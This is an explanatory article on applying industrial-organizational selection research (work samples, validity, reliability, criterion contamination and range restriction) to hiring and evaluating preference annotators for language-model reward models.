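# Work-sample tests and personnel selection research applied to hiring data annotators

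## What preference annotators do and how selection research works

A work-sample test is a hiring test in which the applicant performs part of the job under standard conditions, such as repairing a gearbox or translating a page. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study behavior at work, have spent about a century comparing these tests with ability tests, interviews and other screens to find out which best predict job performance. Companies that build large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) now face a similar problem in choosing *preference annotators*, the people paid to compare model outputs. The companies use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. Its scores then guide the training of the language model.

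### One item, from prompt to reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a large annotation project for which the chipmaker NVIDIA has published the data and full written guidelines. Each item starts with a prompt that a real user sent to a chatbot, often with earlier turns of the conversation. Two of 17 models each write a response. The annotator reads about 6,000 characters on average, or roughly a thousand English words, before judging the responses.

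The annotator first flags and skips any item that contains real personal data, asks for medical or legal advice, or needs knowledge of events after July 2024. For the remaining items, the annotator scores each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and writes 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness score. The annotator then compares the two responses on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The scale has no option for a tie, but there is a separate option if neither response is valid. The annotator also writes 10 to 50 words justifying the choice. Annotators may use a search engine but not a language model.

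In one worked case from the guidelines, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response says Spain, on 13 July in Munich, and the other says England, on 14 July in Berlin. The annotator should prefer the first response, even though it contains two mistakes and the second only one, because it correctly names the winner, which is what the user asked for. An annotator who only counted errors would choose the wrong response. Other rules are closer to house conventions, such as slightly preferring the shorter of two responses that seem tied, and an applicant could not work that rule out from general intelligence alone.

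Three to five annotators judged each item independently. NVIDIA dropped any item that one or more of them marked as having no valid response. For each remaining item, it kept the three choices closest to one another, dropped the item if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. That left 40,476 items, judged by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. At three choices per item, that is about 121,000 choices, an average of only about 19 per annotator.

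The step from choices to a reward model is easiest to see in an older project. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The reward model gives every response a number, $r$, and the difference between two numbers fixes the probability that an annotator will prefer response A to response B:

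$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the choices annotators actually made. Wang and colleagues used a scaled variant of the same rule. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. This count overstates the amount of independent information because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated.

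About 40 contractors did this work. If they had split it evenly, each would have supplied 2.5% of the data, so one bad hire mattered much more than it would among NVIDIA's 6,400.

Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new outputs, and the language model learns to produce outputs that score well. For example, Wang and colleagues trained an existing language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, against their English-language reward model. This raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0.

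### Who does the work

Early public preference datasets relied on crowd workers or volunteers, and Wang and colleagues regard their quality control as limited. For the first dataset in its series, from 2023, NVIDIA accepted only annotators who passed a training course and preliminary assignments. By the 2025 dataset, the company was using specialist pools. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied annotators for general, scientific and programming items, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for items in other languages. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific items, work experience in software engineering for programming items, and fluency for multilingual items.

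Scale AI's annotators mostly said that one response was clearly better, while Translated's mostly rated the two as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced more similar responses. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, but if the first is right, some apparent differences between annotators come from their vendors' training.

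In 2026 much of the specialist work goes through labor middlemen. bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists as contractors for AI laboratories. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor has more than 100,000 experts in its network, according to its chief executive. Surge says it has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. The Dagens PS article also cites pay data compiled by Mercor, which show rates of $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. Most of these figures come from the companies, which are also advertising for workers and clients.

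An annotator's job can change from week to week. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows Katya, a former content marketer who joined Mercor through a video interview with an AI named Melvin. On her first project, people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. A few days later she began another project, rating real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Writing a good answer and recognizing one are different skills, and one interview may not have been a good test of both.

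Laboratories publish little about how they choose among applicants. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of six model families from five organizations. He found that the format of the annotation task was mostly well described, but there was little on how annotators were selected or trained. He also found that developers increasingly rely on model-generated preference data.

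### How selection research works

In a basic selection study, researchers score the applicants, the employer hires some of them, and the researchers later measure how well those people do the job. They then calculate the correlation between the scores and later performance, which ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect straight-line relation.

A *predictor* is anything measured before hiring and used to choose among applicants, such as the share of correct choices on a trial set of 30 comparisons. The *criterion* is the measure of later performance, such as how often the annotator's choices in the second month match those of an expert panel. *Validity* here means the correlation between the two. Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* calls it the most important practical property of a selection method, because the economic value of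 using the method rises in direct proportion to it. As Bechtoldt (1951) pointed out, a criterion at an intermediate stage may become a predictor for a later one. For example, a trial task should predict first-week accuracy, which may itself predict accuracy in month six.

A validity of .30 sounds small, and it helps to turn it into people. Take 100 hires, split them at the median on the test, and split them again at the median on later performance. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of .30 produces this:

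| | Lower half on performance | Upper half on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half on test | 20 | 30 |
| Lower half on test | 30 | 20 |

With a test validity of .30, about 60 of the 100 fall on the matching side, compared with 50 by chance and 67 with a correlation of .50. (The matching share is $\tfrac{1}{2}+\arcsin(r)/\pi$.) The other 40 fall on the wrong side, so the test is a poor way to judge any one applicant, but it is still useful over thousands of applicants.

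*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A trial task's score is reliable if applicants rank in much the same order on the odd-numbered items as on the even-numbered ones. A score based on only ten items may well be unreliable. Unreliability in either the trial task or the record of job performance lowers the observed correlation between them. Suppose a trial task would correlate .50 with a perfect record of annotation quality. If half the variation in the actual record is noise, the study will show a correlation of about .35. A record based on 19 choices per person could easily be that noisy. Researchers therefore often report an *operational validity*, which is the correlation after correcting for errors in the criterion (here, the performance record) and, where justified, for range restriction, described below.

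Agreement between annotators measures how consistently a group labels items, and it is easily confused with the reliability of individual annotators' scores. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of .89, where 1 is perfect agreement, and credit it to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering of outliers. Because the filtering had already removed the choices that disagreed most, the figure overstates agreement among the unfiltered annotations by an unknown amount. Even a perfect kappa wouldn't show that annotators' scores were reliable, because if everyone made identical choices, there would be no differences between annotators for a test to predict.

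The *selection ratio* is the share of applicants who are accepted. Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2%, according to bianet. A low ratio makes a modest test more useful to an employer, but it also makes the test harder to evaluate afterwards, because only people who scored well have performance records. This problem is called *range restriction*. If a test correlates .30 with performance among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted falls to about .19 when the employer admits the top half on that test, and to about .10 when it admits the top 2%. A company that looked only at its own annotators might therefore conclude that its trial task was useless, even though the task had screened out weaker applicants. Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) reviewed validation studies that two leading journals published between 1964 and 1982, and found lower validities in studies where the employer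 had used the test to select people than in studies where it had not.

### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell divided predictors of job performance into signs and samples, a distinction that still organizes much of the field. *Signs* measure a trait, such as reasoning ability, that ought to matter for the job, while *samples* are examples of the job behavior itself. Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, quotes their complaint that psychologists had used tests as "signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways" when they could have been sampling what people characteristically do. They advised searching an applicant's work history for examples of the required behavior and, if there were none, setting a work sample. Samples are appealing because they require fewer assumptions. An employer who relies on a reasoning test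 has to assume that reasoning matters for the job and that the test captures the right kind of reasoning, whereas one who uses a sample mainly has to assume that people will keep doing what they did in the test.

A *trial task* is a set of comparisons like the project's own that the applicant completes before admission. It sits at the sample end if it uses the project's guidelines and realistic responses. A reasoning test sits at the sign end, as does a degree requirement in most cases. A chemistry degree is a sign that someone could spot a wrong reaction mechanism, but it doesn't show whether they would read both responses to the end. Experience as a software engineer is closer to a sample if the engineer spent much of it reviewing other people's code. Interviews can fall almost anywhere between the two ends. An interviewer who shows the applicant two responses and asks them to choose one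 and explain why is taking a small sample. The automated interviews that bianet describes use cadence, enunciation and pacing to gauge how logically a candidate thinks, and these are signs fairly remote from the work.

A test that resembles the job won't necessarily predict how well people do it. Smith recounts a 1971 study by Inskeep in which sewing-machine operators took three tests almost identical to parts of their work. Their scores had essentially no correlation with their piece-rate earnings. Smith suspects that earnings were a poor measure of performance, though Inskeep offered no explanation. When work samples do predict performance well, it may be because they identify people with more experience, or because applicants try harder when they can see the point of a test, rather than because the test resembles the job.

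Robertson and Kandola, whose 1982 review Smith discusses, warned that when the predictor and the criterion are both work samples, a high correlation may show only that two similar tests agree. This problem seems especially likely in annotation. A team often scores applicants on *gold items*, comparisons whose answers it has fixed in advance, and may later score its working annotators on more gold items by the same writers. The two sets of scores could correlate highly while giving very little evidence of how well annotators judge the other comparisons, which make up nearly all the training data.

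Some annotation items, including the one about the football final, have answers that can be checked, just as an examiner can check whether a repaired gearbox runs. A choice between two short stories can't be checked this way, and even the contractors OpenAI had screened agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that what makes a good annotator depends on the developer's purpose. The annotator's role may be to reproduce the developer's own judgment, to supply independent evidence about some fact, or to help decide, as part of a representative group, how the system should behave. Screening for accuracy makes sense for the first purpose and often for the second. For the third, it could make the group less representative and so weaken its claim to be heard. The findings about ordinary jobs that also hold for annotators may well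 be different for the football question than for the short stories.

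## Deciding what counts as good annotation

A company can't test whether a trial task identifies good annotators until it has decided what a good annotator does. Psychologists begin with a *job analysis*, a list of the tasks in a job and the abilities each requires. They then look for a *criterion*, or measure of job performance, that covers as much of the list as possible.

### The parts of the job

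NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference are detailed enough to support a rough job analysis.

| Task | What the annotator does in NVIDIA's project | Ability it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Reading closely | Reads about a thousand words per item, often including earlier turns of the conversation | Comprehension and sustained attention |
| Checking facts | Looks up doubtful claims with a search engine | Subject knowledge, and a sense of which claims to doubt |
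| Applying guidelines | Skips items containing personal data; slightly prefers the shorter of two responses that seem tied | Learning rules and following them, including rules the annotator would not have chosen |
| Weighing conflicting criteria | Decides that naming the right football champion matters more than getting the date wrong | Judgment about what the user needs |
| Justifying a choice | Writes 10 to 50 words explaining the preference | Clear writing, and some insight into one's own reasons |

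An annotator can have one of these abilities and lack another. A retired chemist may spot a wrong reaction mechanism but keep forgetting the rule about length. A conscientious student who follows every rule may miss the chemistry error. A criterion that records only the final choice can't distinguish these two annotators. It also rewards luck, since an annotator who always picks the first response gets the football item right. The written justification is the best evidence of how someone reached a choice, but reading it takes an auditor far longer than comparing two numbers.

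### Supervisors' ratings and item-by-item audits

In most jobs, the criterion is a supervisor's rating. Researchers measure its reliability by having two supervisors rate the same employees and correlating the two sets of ratings. The best-known estimate is .52, from a 1996 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) which, as Shen (2014) reports, covered 14,650 people. Validation researchers have generally used figures between .52 and .60. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found a reliability of .65 overall, with .68 for nonmanagerial jobs and .57 for managerial ones.

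Even with a reliability of .65, about a third of the variation in one supervisor's ratings is error or private opinion. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that such error makes a test look less valid than it is. A true correlation of .50 between test scores and job performance would appear as about .36 if the ratings had a reliability of .52, and as about .40 if they had a reliability of .65.

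Annotation looks much easier to measure. Every choice is recorded, and an auditor who has never met the annotator can check the choices one at a time. Chance errors also affect the score less as the audit grows. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how a test's reliability rises with its length. If 20 audited choices give a score with a reliability of .40, then 80 similar choices should give about .73. NVIDIA's annotators averaged only about 19 choices each, so a company can audit that many choices only for people who stay a while.

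The auditor also needs a standard to compare each choice with, but a preference item typically has no "true label", as Liu, Wang and colleagues note in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). A longer audit measures agreement with the auditor's chosen standard more precisely, but it can't supply the missing label.

### Four candidate criteria

The usual standard is a set of gold items, which already have labels accepted as correct. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, describe how organizations mix these items into the ordinary work. A high score on them suggests that the annotator reads carefully, knows the relevant facts and follows the guidelines.

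A gold item better distinguishes careful annotators from careless ones when more people agree on the answer. In the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, a careful person's choice is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, and a careless person's choice is a coin flip. If 95% of people prefer the same response, a careful annotator will match a careful expert about 90% of the time (.95² + .05²), while a careless annotator will match 50% of the time. If the population splits 70 to 30, the careful annotator's match rate falls to 58%, while the careless annotator's stays at 50%. This is one reason why *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends gold items with very certain answers. The paper also recommends writing them to look like normal items.

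Such items are good at catching carelessness but poor at measuring judgment on close calls. An attentive annotator with no feel for writing can get a perfect score. Annotators who know more than the expert who wrote the key are the most likely to lose points unfairly. Expert-labeled data contain many mistakes. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 6.1% of the labels are wrong in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a widely used dataset of names in news text, and 23.9% in TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organizations. On a 100-item key with six errors, an annotator who made no mistakes would score 94, and one who made the same six mistakes as the expert would score 100.

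An organization can score annotators without an answer key by giving several people the same item and comparing each person's answer with the majority's. This is a good way to spot someone who has misread the guidelines or stopped paying attention, but it misses errors that most of the group makes. If four annotators accept a plausible but impossible reaction mechanism and a chemist rejects it, the chemist gets the worst score. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) describes SummEval, a 2021 project in which crowd workers agreed reasonably well with one another and experts agreed well with one another, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. An annotator's score could therefore have been high or low depending on which group they were compared with.

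The agreement statistic itself can also mislead. For the benchmark *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of situations were properly constructed. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here both are .995, because someone who accepts everything would match the other annotator 99.5% of the time without looking at a single pair. Kappa is therefore zero, although the annotators differed on one pair in 200. Correlations have a different weakness, as Klie and colleagues note: two annotators can correlate almost perfectly while one of them consistently gives much higher scores.

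A company can also show annotators an item they have already judged and see whether they give the same answer. This measures stability without assuming that anyone else's answer is right. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), every repeated rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale, even though the researchers had reversed the order of the two responses. Without the reversal, an annotator who always picked the response on the left would have looked perfectly consistent. The correlation between different annotators' overall ratings was only .467. Within one point is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between people rather than carelessness.

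Annotators can be inconsistent for several reasons, and a repeat test does not distinguish between them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. That spread is hard to explain except as noise. Another annotator rated a chatbot's neutral reply to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time. The reply could fairly be called balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have focused on a different quality each time.

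Close pairs also make people look less consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had originally called one response "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. An annotator who happens to get many close pairs would therefore score badly on consistency. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) avoided this by repeating the same 20 scenarios, out of 1,800, for every participant, and then gave more weight to the more consistent participants.

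Annotators who consistently apply the wrong standard benefit most from a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person may pass every retest and still fail to measure what the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral measures explained little or none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency. A company that adopted consistency as a criterion could hardly predict it from a questionnaire, and would probably have to include repeated items in the trial task.

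Improvement in the reward model is the criterion closest to what the company is paying for, but it is nearly useless for judging one person. Liu, Wang and colleagues call downstream performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one annotator's effort. The average NVIDIA annotator supplied about 0.016% of the choices. If NVIDIA retrained its reward model without that person, chance differences between training runs would probably be larger than any effect. OpenAI, with about 40 contractors, could more plausibly have tried this test. Even then, a careless contractor would have looked fine if careful colleagues had covered the same kinds of prompts, and a careful one would have looked dispensable if the model already handled her prompts well. The criterion makes more sense for groups. A company could train one reward model on each vendor's data, using the same prompts, and compare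 the results.

### One disputed item under three models of annotation

The choice among these criteria depends on which of Coyne's three purposes the annotators serve. He calls the purposes *extension* (of the designers' own judgment), *evidence* and *authority*.

An item based on one of Coyne's examples shows how the definition of good annotation can affect an annotator's score. A user asks who won the 2020 US presidential election. Response A says that Joe Biden won. Response B politely declines to discuss the matter. Suppose the research team labels B as better because it wants the chatbot to stay out of election disputes. An annotator who chooses A would be marked wrong if good annotation means matching the team's label.

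Under extension, the annotator made a mistake even though Response A is true, because her job was to choose as the designers would have. They can overrule her without giving a further reason. Agreement with the researchers is a sound criterion here because it directly measures what they want. Coyne reads OpenAI's InstructGPT project this way. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff for applicants.

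Fairness still requires that annotators know whose judgment they are supposed to reproduce. Coyne points out that some of OpenAI's instructions simply asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator who chose A because it was truthful would have followed that instruction and still lost a point.

If annotation is treated as evidence, the answer depends on what the annotator is giving evidence about. If the question is who won the election, the election record answers it. The researchers' label would be a good key if they had checked the record and labeled the responses for accuracy, but their preference for B reflects a policy about refusals. Coyne sees no reason to think that designers know more than annotators about medication dosage, so a pharmacist's annotations on that subject should be scored using reference works or other pharmacists' judgments.

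The evidence might instead concern public opinion, such as whether most users would find the refusal acceptable. In that case, the researchers' views are just a few more opinions from an unusual group. A company could use a proper survey to score an annotator hired as a good judge of public opinion. It couldn't score someone recruited as one member of a representative sample, because she can't be wrong about her own preferences. When annotations serve as evidence, agreement with researchers is therefore a sound measure only for facts the researchers have checked, not for the community's preferences.

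Coyne reads a 2022 Anthropic project as taking something like the evidence approach. Anthropic selected crowd workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. It did not filter them by agreement, but it banned a few whose work was very poor.

Under the authority model, the annotator's choice of A is a vote. Coyne recommends this model for the election item because, although there is a fact about who won, the public should have a say in whether a widely used system refuses to state it. Removing the annotator for disagreeing with the researchers would defeat the purpose of asking her. Agreement with other annotators is also an inappropriate standard, since a representative group should disagree wherever the public does.

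One objection is that contractors answering a company's questions have no real authority. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then avoid interfering with them. The comparison is fair in principle, but it holds only if the company accepts results it dislikes, and Coyne concedes that companies seldom explicitly agree to this. A company that screens applicants for agreement with its own staff can hardly claim that the choices of the people it hires represent the public's views.

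Some checks still make sense when annotators have authority over the answer, because an annotator who clicks at random isn't representing anyone. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses to see whether annotators noticed. Items like these test attention without favoring any opinion.

Most projects contain items of all these kinds. Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own purpose, and selection could follow the same split. The company would score an annotator's tone judgments against the team's labels and factual accuracy against a checked key. On contested political items, it would score only attention. This is more work than computing a single percentage, and each score would be less reliable because it would rest on fewer items. But a single percentage would treat the vote for Response A and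 a wrong drug dose as the same kind of error.

### When the test leaks into the criterion

Even a well-chosen criterion can give a false result if it isn't independent of the test. Psychologists call this *criterion contamination*. In ordinary jobs, it typically happens when the supervisor who rates an employee's performance has seen the employee's test score or gave the test. A supervisor who remembers that an employee did well on the test may notice the employee's good work and excuse mistakes.

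Contamination can have a very large effect. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) pooled studies of work samples and excluded those in which the person who judged job performance had also scored or supervised the test. The remaining studies gave an average correlation of .26, while six contaminated correlations averaged .69. If 100 hires are split at the median on both the test and job performance, about 58 fall in the same half on both when the correlation is .26, and about 74 do when it is .69. Contamination may not account for the whole gap, because there were only six contaminated correlations and some of them concerned success in training instead of performance on the job. But an employer who saw .69 would think its test was outstanding when the real correlation might be ordinary.

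Annotation companies can reproduce this fault by letting the person who marked an applicant's trial task also review the applicant's first month of work. They can fix that by hiding names and scores from reviewers. Robertson and Kandola's warning about two similar tests applies to a less visible version, in which one team writes the answer keys for both the trial task and the later audit. This can inflate the result even if nobody knows an applicant's score.

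Suppose that 30% of the variation in trial scores comes from skill at the job, 20% from how closely an applicant happens to share the key writers' habits, and 50% from chance. The habits might include a liking for bullet points or a low tolerance for hedging. If audit scores break down the same way and the same people wrote the audit key, skill and shared habits both contribute to the correlation between the two scores, which will be .50. If an independent team with different habits writes the audit key, only skill contributes and the correlation falls to .30, so a company that used only the first audit key would mistake the extra .20 for validity.

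Teams develop such habits quickly. Lee and colleagues asked pairs of researchers to write guidelines for rating chatbot replies, starting from the same short definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Two of the pairs rated 50 replies, met for half an hour to discuss their differences, and repeated the process until their average kappa reached .7. But on all three qualities, researchers still agreed less with members of the other pair than with their own partner. The gap was smaller for appropriateness, perhaps because people already share an idea of what it means. The comparison involved only four people, so it can't show how large the effect usually is, but it does show that two careful teams can start from the same definitions and end up with different keys.

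Whether shared habits count as contamination again depends on the purpose of the annotation. Under extension, a team that likes bullet points may want a chatbot that uses them, and an annotator with the same taste is a better annotator for that team. But habits that belong only to the two employees who wrote the key still inflate the correlation, because the company wants annotators to reproduce its policy, not those employees' quirks. If annotators are meant to supply evidence about facts, any advantage from sharing the team's taste is contamination.

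Measuring annotators' agreement with one another instead of with the answer key doesn't solve the problem when they all passed the same trial. The company admitted them partly because they shared the habits of the people who wrote the key, and those habits will tend to make them agree with one another.

A trial task and an audit are easy to confuse because they can look exactly alike. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) includes the view that the line between predictor and criterion is superficial for work samples, since one sample can measure present performance and predict later success. That may be true of the tests, but different people still need to write the trial key and the audit key. The simplest safeguard is for the audit key's writers to use the same guidelines on new items, without seeing the trial key or anyone's trial score.

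One independent expert may not be enough to produce a reliable audit key. For ratings of spoken responses, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that moderate reliability took three or four raters per item, and that good reliability would take about nine times as much annotation as a single rating. A key based on one person's opinion could therefore avoid contamination but be noisy enough to make a useful trial task look worthless.

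## What predicts performance in ordinary jobs

For over twenty years, the standard summary of research on hiring tests was Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review of 19 predictors, which had been cited more than 6,500 times by 2023. It put cognitive ability tests at the center of a good selection system. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues recalculated the figures. Most of the estimates fell, and cognitive ability dropped from joint second place to fifth. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked out what the new figures mean for employers.

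| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from past hires' results | .35 | .38 | .26 to .50 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 to .57 |
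| Situational judgment test | not included | .26 | .13 to .39 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .40 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 to .21 |

All the estimates are operational validities. The last column allows for the fact that a test works better in some workplaces than in others. In about one workplace in ten, the true validity would be below the lower figure, and in another one in ten it would be above the upper figure. (The lower figures are Sackett and colleagues' own, and the upper ones follow from their standard deviations.)

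If 100 hires are split at the median as before, about 64 fall in the same half on job performance as on a structured interview. The figure is about 60 for an ability test, 56 for an unstructured interview and 52 for years of experience.

Estimates of how well work samples predict job performance fell because better studies replaced doubtful ones. The estimates for ability tests and interviews fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues rejected a statistical correction, and psychologists still disagree about whether they were right.

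### Work samples

Work samples ranked first in 1998 because of an estimate of .54 that Hunter and Hunter published in 1984. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* points out that Hunter and Hunter did not record which studies they used. Sackett and colleagues trace the 1998 figure to a 1974 narrative review by Asher and Sciarrino, which had serious faults. The review counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples, along with tests in which people only chose a response to a described situation. Some of its correlations came from studies that compared the top third of people with the bottom third and left out everyone in between, which inflates a true correlation of .30 to about .36. Criterion contamination affected other correlations.

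The 2005 meta-analysis excluded all of these. It found 54 usable correlations, covering 10,469 people, with an average of .26, or .33 after correcting for error in the performance measures. Hunter and Hunter had corrected their .54 for the same kind of error, so the lower figure mostly reflects the different set of studies. Even the studies in the new set published up to 1982 gave only .40 after correction, well below .54, and later ones gave .31.

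The type of job made surprisingly little difference to how well work samples predicted performance. Military and civilian studies gave similar results, and there was no clear trend from simple jobs to complex ones. Work samples also predicted supervisors' ratings about as well as they predicted objective measures such as output. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use a work sample in a new occupation, although comparing two paragraphs of text is very different from most of the jobs in these studies.

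A bigger worry is that 53 of the 54 correlations came from people already doing the job and only one came from applicants, although psychologists have long recommended work samples as hiring tests. An employee's score partly reflects what she has learned since she was hired, which an applicant hasn't had the chance to learn. If the employer trains new hires well, some applicants with poor scores will catch up, and the test will predict performance less well than the employee studies suggest. But applicants probably differ more in skill than employees do, which would make the test predict better. One applicant study isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

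Work samples also overlap with ability tests. The two correlated .32 on average, and military studies that corrected for range restriction suggest the correlation could be as high as .48. In the meta-analysis, adding a work sample to an ability test raised validity by only .06, though neither test could be corrected for range restriction in that calculation. A rough calculation using the validities in the table and a correlation of .32 gives a combined validity of .39, which is .08 higher than the ability test alone and .06 higher than the work sample alone.

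Work samples suit applicants who already have the skill. A mechanic can show an employer how well she repairs a gearbox, but a school-leaver who fails the same test may have no talent for mechanics or may never have seen a gearbox. An employer who plans to train people needs to know which is true, but can't tell from the score. Sackett and colleagues therefore say that work samples and job knowledge tests aren't generally suitable for entry-level jobs whose skills people learn after they start.

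Preference annotation is partly an entry-level job in this sense. Most educated adults can already tell when one of two answers ignores the question, but almost none know a house rule such as NVIDIA's about length. A trial task that tested applicants on this rule without first teaching it would mainly identify people who had worked on a similar project. If applicants study the guidelines first, the task also tests how well they learn new rules, which the job requires.

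### Job knowledge, situational judgment and experience

Job knowledge tests predict performance better than work samples in the revised table, but only when the knowledge is specific to the job. A 1993 meta-analysis by Dye and colleagues, the source of Sackett and colleagues' estimate, found an average uncorrected correlation of .22 across 164 studies. Some of the tests had little to do with the work, such as a test of mechanical aptitude for stenographers. In the 59 studies whose tests matched the job, the average was .31, or .40 after correcting for error in the performance ratings. An annotation company hiring people to judge chemistry answers should therefore expect 20 questions on reaction mechanisms to predict performance better than a general science quiz.

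A *situational judgment test* describes a problem at work and offers several ways to deal with it. Depending on the version, applicants say either what a person should do or what they would do themselves, and both versions have a validity of .26. In the three studies that gave the same people a work sample and a situational judgment test, scores on the two correlated only .13. Three studies are too few to rely on, but the low correlation suggests that knowing how to handle a situation is different from being able to do the task.

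Years of experience barely predict job performance. The older correlation of .18 came mostly from comparing current employees who had spent more or less time in the same job. That is a poor guide to hiring, since an employer wants to know whether experience gained elsewhere will help. A 2019 meta-analysis of 32 studies and 8,463 people found a correlation of only .06, or .07 after correction. The people in these studies all had enough background to be hired, and among them extra years made little difference. A company may still be right to require programming experience for coding items, but it gains little by preferring someone with ten years of experience to someone with three.

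### Why the estimate for cognitive ability fell

A *cognitive ability test* measures reasoning with words, numbers or shapes. Schmidt and Hunter took their figure of .51 from Hunter's 1983 analysis of 515 studies by the US Employment Service. In jobs of medium complexity, test scores had an average correlation of .28 with supervisors' ratings. Hunter raised this to .36 to allow for error in the ratings, and then to .51 to allow for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues reject the correction for range restriction, which accounts for most of the increase.

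To correct for range restriction, a researcher needs to know how much more widely scores vary among applicants than among the people hired. Suppose a company gives every applicant a reasoning test and hires exactly the top half. The standard deviation of the scores, which measures their spread, will be 60% as large among the people hired as among all applicants. The ratio of the applicants' standard deviation to the employees' is then 1 divided by .60, or 1.67, so a researcher who finds a modest correlation among the employees can justifiably raise it a lot.

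Employers rarely hire this way, however, and most validation studies don't follow applicants at all. In about 80% of them, the researchers gave the test to current employees, whom the company had hired on some other basis, such as an interview. Selection on the interview narrows the reasoning scores only to the extent that the two are related. Sackett and colleagues' equations for this case reduce to

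$$s_x = \sqrt{1 - r^2(1 - s_z^2)}$$

Here $s_z$ is the spread of interview scores among the people hired, as a share of the spread among applicants, $r$ is the correlation between the interview and the reasoning test, and $s_x$ is the remaining spread of reasoning scores. If the company hired the half of applicants with the highest interview scores, $s_z$ is .60. With a correlation of .30 between interview and test, $s_x$ is .97, so the spread of reasoning scores has hardly narrowed. With a correlation of .50, about the highest Sackett and colleagues found between different kinds of predictors, $s_x$ is .92. The proper correction ratio would then be about 1.09 instead of 1.67.

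Earlier researchers could calculate the ratio only in studies that had tested applicants, where it tends to be large. They then applied the average ratio to all their studies. For example, a 2003 meta-analysis of European research found 120 studies of ability tests but had ratios for only 20, which averaged 1.61. It used that average to raise its estimate from .40 to .62, even though 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

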